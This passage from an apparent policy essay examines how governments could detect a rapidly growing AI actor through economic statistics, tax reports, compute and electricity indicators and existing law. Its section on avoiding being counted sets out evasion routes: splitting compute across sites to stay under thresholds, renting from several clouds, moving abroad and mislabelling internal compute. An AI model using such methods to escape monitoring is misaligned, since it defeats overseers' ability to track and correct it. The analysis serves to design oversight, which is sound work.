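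| Reorganised production | Audits of workflows; time taken per unit of output | Could show work moving from people to machines inside a company |

They also explain why data on purchases alone would not show the change. Input-output tables for the Industrial Revolution, had they existed, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Statisticians would have needed to count factories and textile workers to see that.

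Existing surveys mostly record whether a company uses AI, which puts a shop with one chatbot in the same category as a company run entirely by AI. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys in which about 20% of businesses were using or testing AI.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) notes that the US national accounts have no line for AI. BEA economists have proposed filling the gap with a satellite account, a separate set of accounts on one subject that stays linked to the main ones. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) explain how such an account could combine AI production from different industries. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) also calls for one. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the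 end of the year, covering activities such as building data centres and developing algorithms.

Britain is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* set out a plan for an account of this kind and identified the product categories it might cover. ONS lists residency and economic ownership among the problems it still has to solve, and these same problems put so much foreign production in Irish GDP.

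A satellite account can correct some omissions, for example by putting software that a company writes for itself on a separate line. But the account would still describe industries, and confidentiality rules would stop a statistical office from publishing a line that revealed a single company. The account would also probably arrive late. BEA's *Digital Economy* lists a similar account whose figures for 2022 came out in December 2023.

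*Counting AI*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, proposes a faster index based on the token counts that AI companies already keep for their models. The companies could convert these counts into a common unit and report the totals by customers' industry and region, almost immediately. To protect privacy, they would remove customers' identities before sharing the data, so the index could not identify an AI actor.

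The Brookings article also recommends that statisticians record AI services that companies produce for themselves, such as an insurer's own model for processing claims. This might not change GDP, but it would at least produce a figure for the internal work.

### What a company could report about its own AI use

An AI company could report how much of its computing serves customers and how much serves the company itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. Both estimates are based on press reports.

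The best basis for such a report would be a physical quantity, accompanied by its value at cost and at market price. Suppose an AI company runs 1 million H100-equivalents all year and uses 40% of them itself. Two years later it runs 3 million, but still uses 600,000 to serve customers.

| Computing the company uses itself | Year 1 | Year 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 2.4 million | 6-fold |
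| Value at cost ($1.00 an hour, then $0.50) | $3.5 billion | $10.5 billion | 3-fold |
| Value at market price ($2.00 an hour, then $1.50) | $7.0 billion | $31.5 billion | 4.5-fold |

The company's customers receive no more computing than before, so its sales could be flat or falling. Reporting both values makes it harder for the company to hide what it is doing by choosing a convenient transfer price. If the two values diverge widely, an investigator has a reason to ask why.

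Companies could also report ratios such as profit per worker. Coyle and Poquiz recommend watching labour's share of income for a similar reason. But an actor that spends everything on expansion may have no profit. Anthropic's spending on computing rose by about 75% in the third quarter of 2026, but it reported an operating loss, so its profit per worker was negative.

High profits per worker are also ambiguous, since they could come from a shell office in a tax haven or from an automated factory. An extra column for electricity use would help tell the two apart.

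| | Ordinary factory | Shell office | Automated factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Employees | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit per employee | $20,000 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Electricity, gigawatt-hours | 30 | 0.02 | 300 |

### Country-by-country tax reports

Governments already collect a report like this for tax purposes. Under rules that the OECD agreed in 2015, a multinational with revenue of at least €750 million has to file a report with the tax authority in its home country. For each country where it operates, it lists sales to outsiders, sales within its own group, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets such as buildings and machines. The tax authority then shares the report with other countries where the group operates.

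These reports fill many of the gaps in public company records that hampered Tørsløv and his co-authors. In 2020 the OECD published its first statistics from the reports, covering nearly 4,000 groups in 2016. Multinationals reported 25% of their profits in "investment hubs", places with very large foreign investment relative to GDP, but had only 4% of their employees and 11% of their tangible assets there. Some of the early reports counted profits twice because companies included dividends from their own subsidiaries, but that alone would be hard put to explain so wide a gap.

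The OECD tells tax authorities to use the reports to decide which companies to examine, not to calculate the tax they owe. An AI report could serve the same purpose. A few comparable figures would show investigators which company to examine, and the investigators could then ask it for more information.

The tax reports would need several changes to be useful for tracking an AI actor. A company with a huge stock of self-built machines but only €700 million of sales doesn't have to file one, because the threshold is based on revenue from outsiders. A threshold based on computing power or electricity use would close this gap. The reports also list machines at book value, which for self-built machines is usually what they cost to build minus depreciation.

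The reports would also have to come out sooner. A company has 12 months after the end of its financial year to file one. An actor that doubled in size every year would, by that deadline, be 2.8 times its average size during the year reported. The OECD published its first statistics from these reports more than three years after the year they covered.

A newer EU law requires large multinationals to publish some of these figures themselves, starting with financial years that began after June 2024. They must report each EU country separately but can combine most other countries into one total, and the law doesn't require them to report tangible assets.

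### What the law requires now

No American or EU law appears to require a company to report how much of its own AI it uses. The closest is probably California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A summary can describe the risks without including how many chips or agents the company uses.

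The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training and the energy the model consumes, and to show regulators this information on request. But these duties start only when a company puts a model on the market. Under the act's introductory text, a model doesn't count as on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An actor that used its best model only in this way might therefore never have to document it.

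The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that came closer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Securities law generally requires a listed American company to report sales between its main business segments if its managers use those figures, and to explain how it prices those sales. But managers largely decide what the segments are, and AI that one segment both produces and uses isn't included in these figures.

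These filings occasionally indicate who uses computing capacity that other companies own. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said in its latest annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting capacity from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase.

### How an actor could avoid being counted

A company could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its computing capacity across sites. Twenty separate sites with 49,000 H100-equivalents each would all have fallen below the 2023 order's cluster threshold, despite having 980,000 in total. Regulators could instead add up the capacity of all sites under common control, as tax authorities do when they apply the €750 million threshold to a whole group. The company might respond by transferring sites to friendly companies it didn't formally own.

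Renting can also hide how much computing a lab uses, because a lab that rents from five cloud companies is only one customer among many to each of them. If cloud companies had to identify their large customers and report how much each one used, a regulator could add up the lab's use across all five. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a "Know Your Customer" rule, the American government can't know how Chinese companies use computing.

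Chip smuggling gives some evidence of how well evasion works. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%.

According to the same research, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so hiding $1 billion of chips this way might cost an extra $500 million to $1 billion. That makes chip counts far more expensive to falsify than transfer prices. Inspections can also reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to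 China, though investigators haven't established this.

An actor could also move abroad. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries, which export controls generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate. The smuggling figures don't include these rentals. A reporting duty on a group's worldwide operations would cover sites abroad, as country-by-country reports do, but only if the parent company stayed in a country that imposed the duty.

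Misreporting of internal use would be the hardest to catch. A company could label 500,000 research chips "customer service" without changing its purchases, electricity bill or number of chips. Regulators could compare the claim with customers' payments, since computing that serves paying customers should bring in money. But the company could still attribute missing revenue to free services.

### The cost to trade secrets

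How a lab divides its computing is commercially sensitive. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift towards training that a new model is coming, and a list of large sites could help thieves or saboteurs. Companies would also resist reporting a market value for internal work, because tax authorities might use that value against them.

Total capacity seems less sensitive than its internal split. OpenAI published its power capacity voluntarily, and CoreWeave has kept growing since disclosing its chip counts. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish totals and report the internal split to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would need legal permission to act on what it learned, which statistical offices generally lack.

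Delaying publication would protect secrets but could make the figures useless. EU rules on public tax reporting let companies withhold commercially sensitive information for up to five years. An actor that doubled in size every year would be 32 times as large after five years.

### Are existing powers enough?

Governments can already obtain much of this information. Tax authorities can demand a company's internal records, and competition authorities can investigate mergers and dominant companies. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. Securities law alone was enough to make Anthropic's future commitments public. New reporting rules would add paperwork for every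 company above the threshold to find, at most, a handful of powerful actors.

This argument is good when a government already suspects a particular company, but weaker when nobody knows whom to ask. The Federal Trade Commission's staff took a year to publish their report on the AI partnerships, and a single study doesn't produce a series that shows change. Tax inspectors ask about taxable income, and competition authorities usually look at one market at a time. Securities law would do little about a company with no outside investors.

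Adding a few questions to forms that large companies already file would cover much of the gap at little cost. The questions could cover total computing, electricity use and the share of AI work that the company keeps for itself, and could apply to any group whose computing exceeds a set amount. Cloud companies and utilities could supply the matching figures. None of this would work if the AI actor were a state, since it could exempt its own facilities. Foreign governments would then have to rely on their own companies' sales records and on what they could see from outside.

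The table rates each indicator on the four tests, assuming that governments could get the data from whoever holds it.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Does it change clearly? | Early enough? | Right actor? | Costly to falsify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Yes, until the actor makes its own chips | Within months | Finds the owner, who may not be the user | Yes, for purchased chips |
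| Computing used | AI labs and cloud companies | Yes, but it misses better algorithms | Within months | Yes | Yes for rented chips, less so inside a large group |
| Electricity at each site | Utilities | Yes, but it misses better chips | Within days | Only after tracing the tenants | Yes, unless the site makes its own power |
| Robot counts | Robot manufacturers | Only for robots that someone sells | About nine months late | No | No, for self-built robots |
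| Growth of self-built capital | The actor | Yes | Yes, with frequent reports | Yes | Only with inspections |
| AI satellite account | Statistical offices | Partly | Often a year late | No | Varies with the source data |
| Token index | AI companies | Yes, but tokens are an uneven measure of work | Almost immediately | No | No, for internal use |
| Share of AI used internally | The actor | Yes | Yes, with quarterly reports | Yes | Only if others report matching figures |
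| Profit per worker | Companies and tax authorities | Not if the actor spends its profits on growth | A year or more late | Yes, for a whole group | No |
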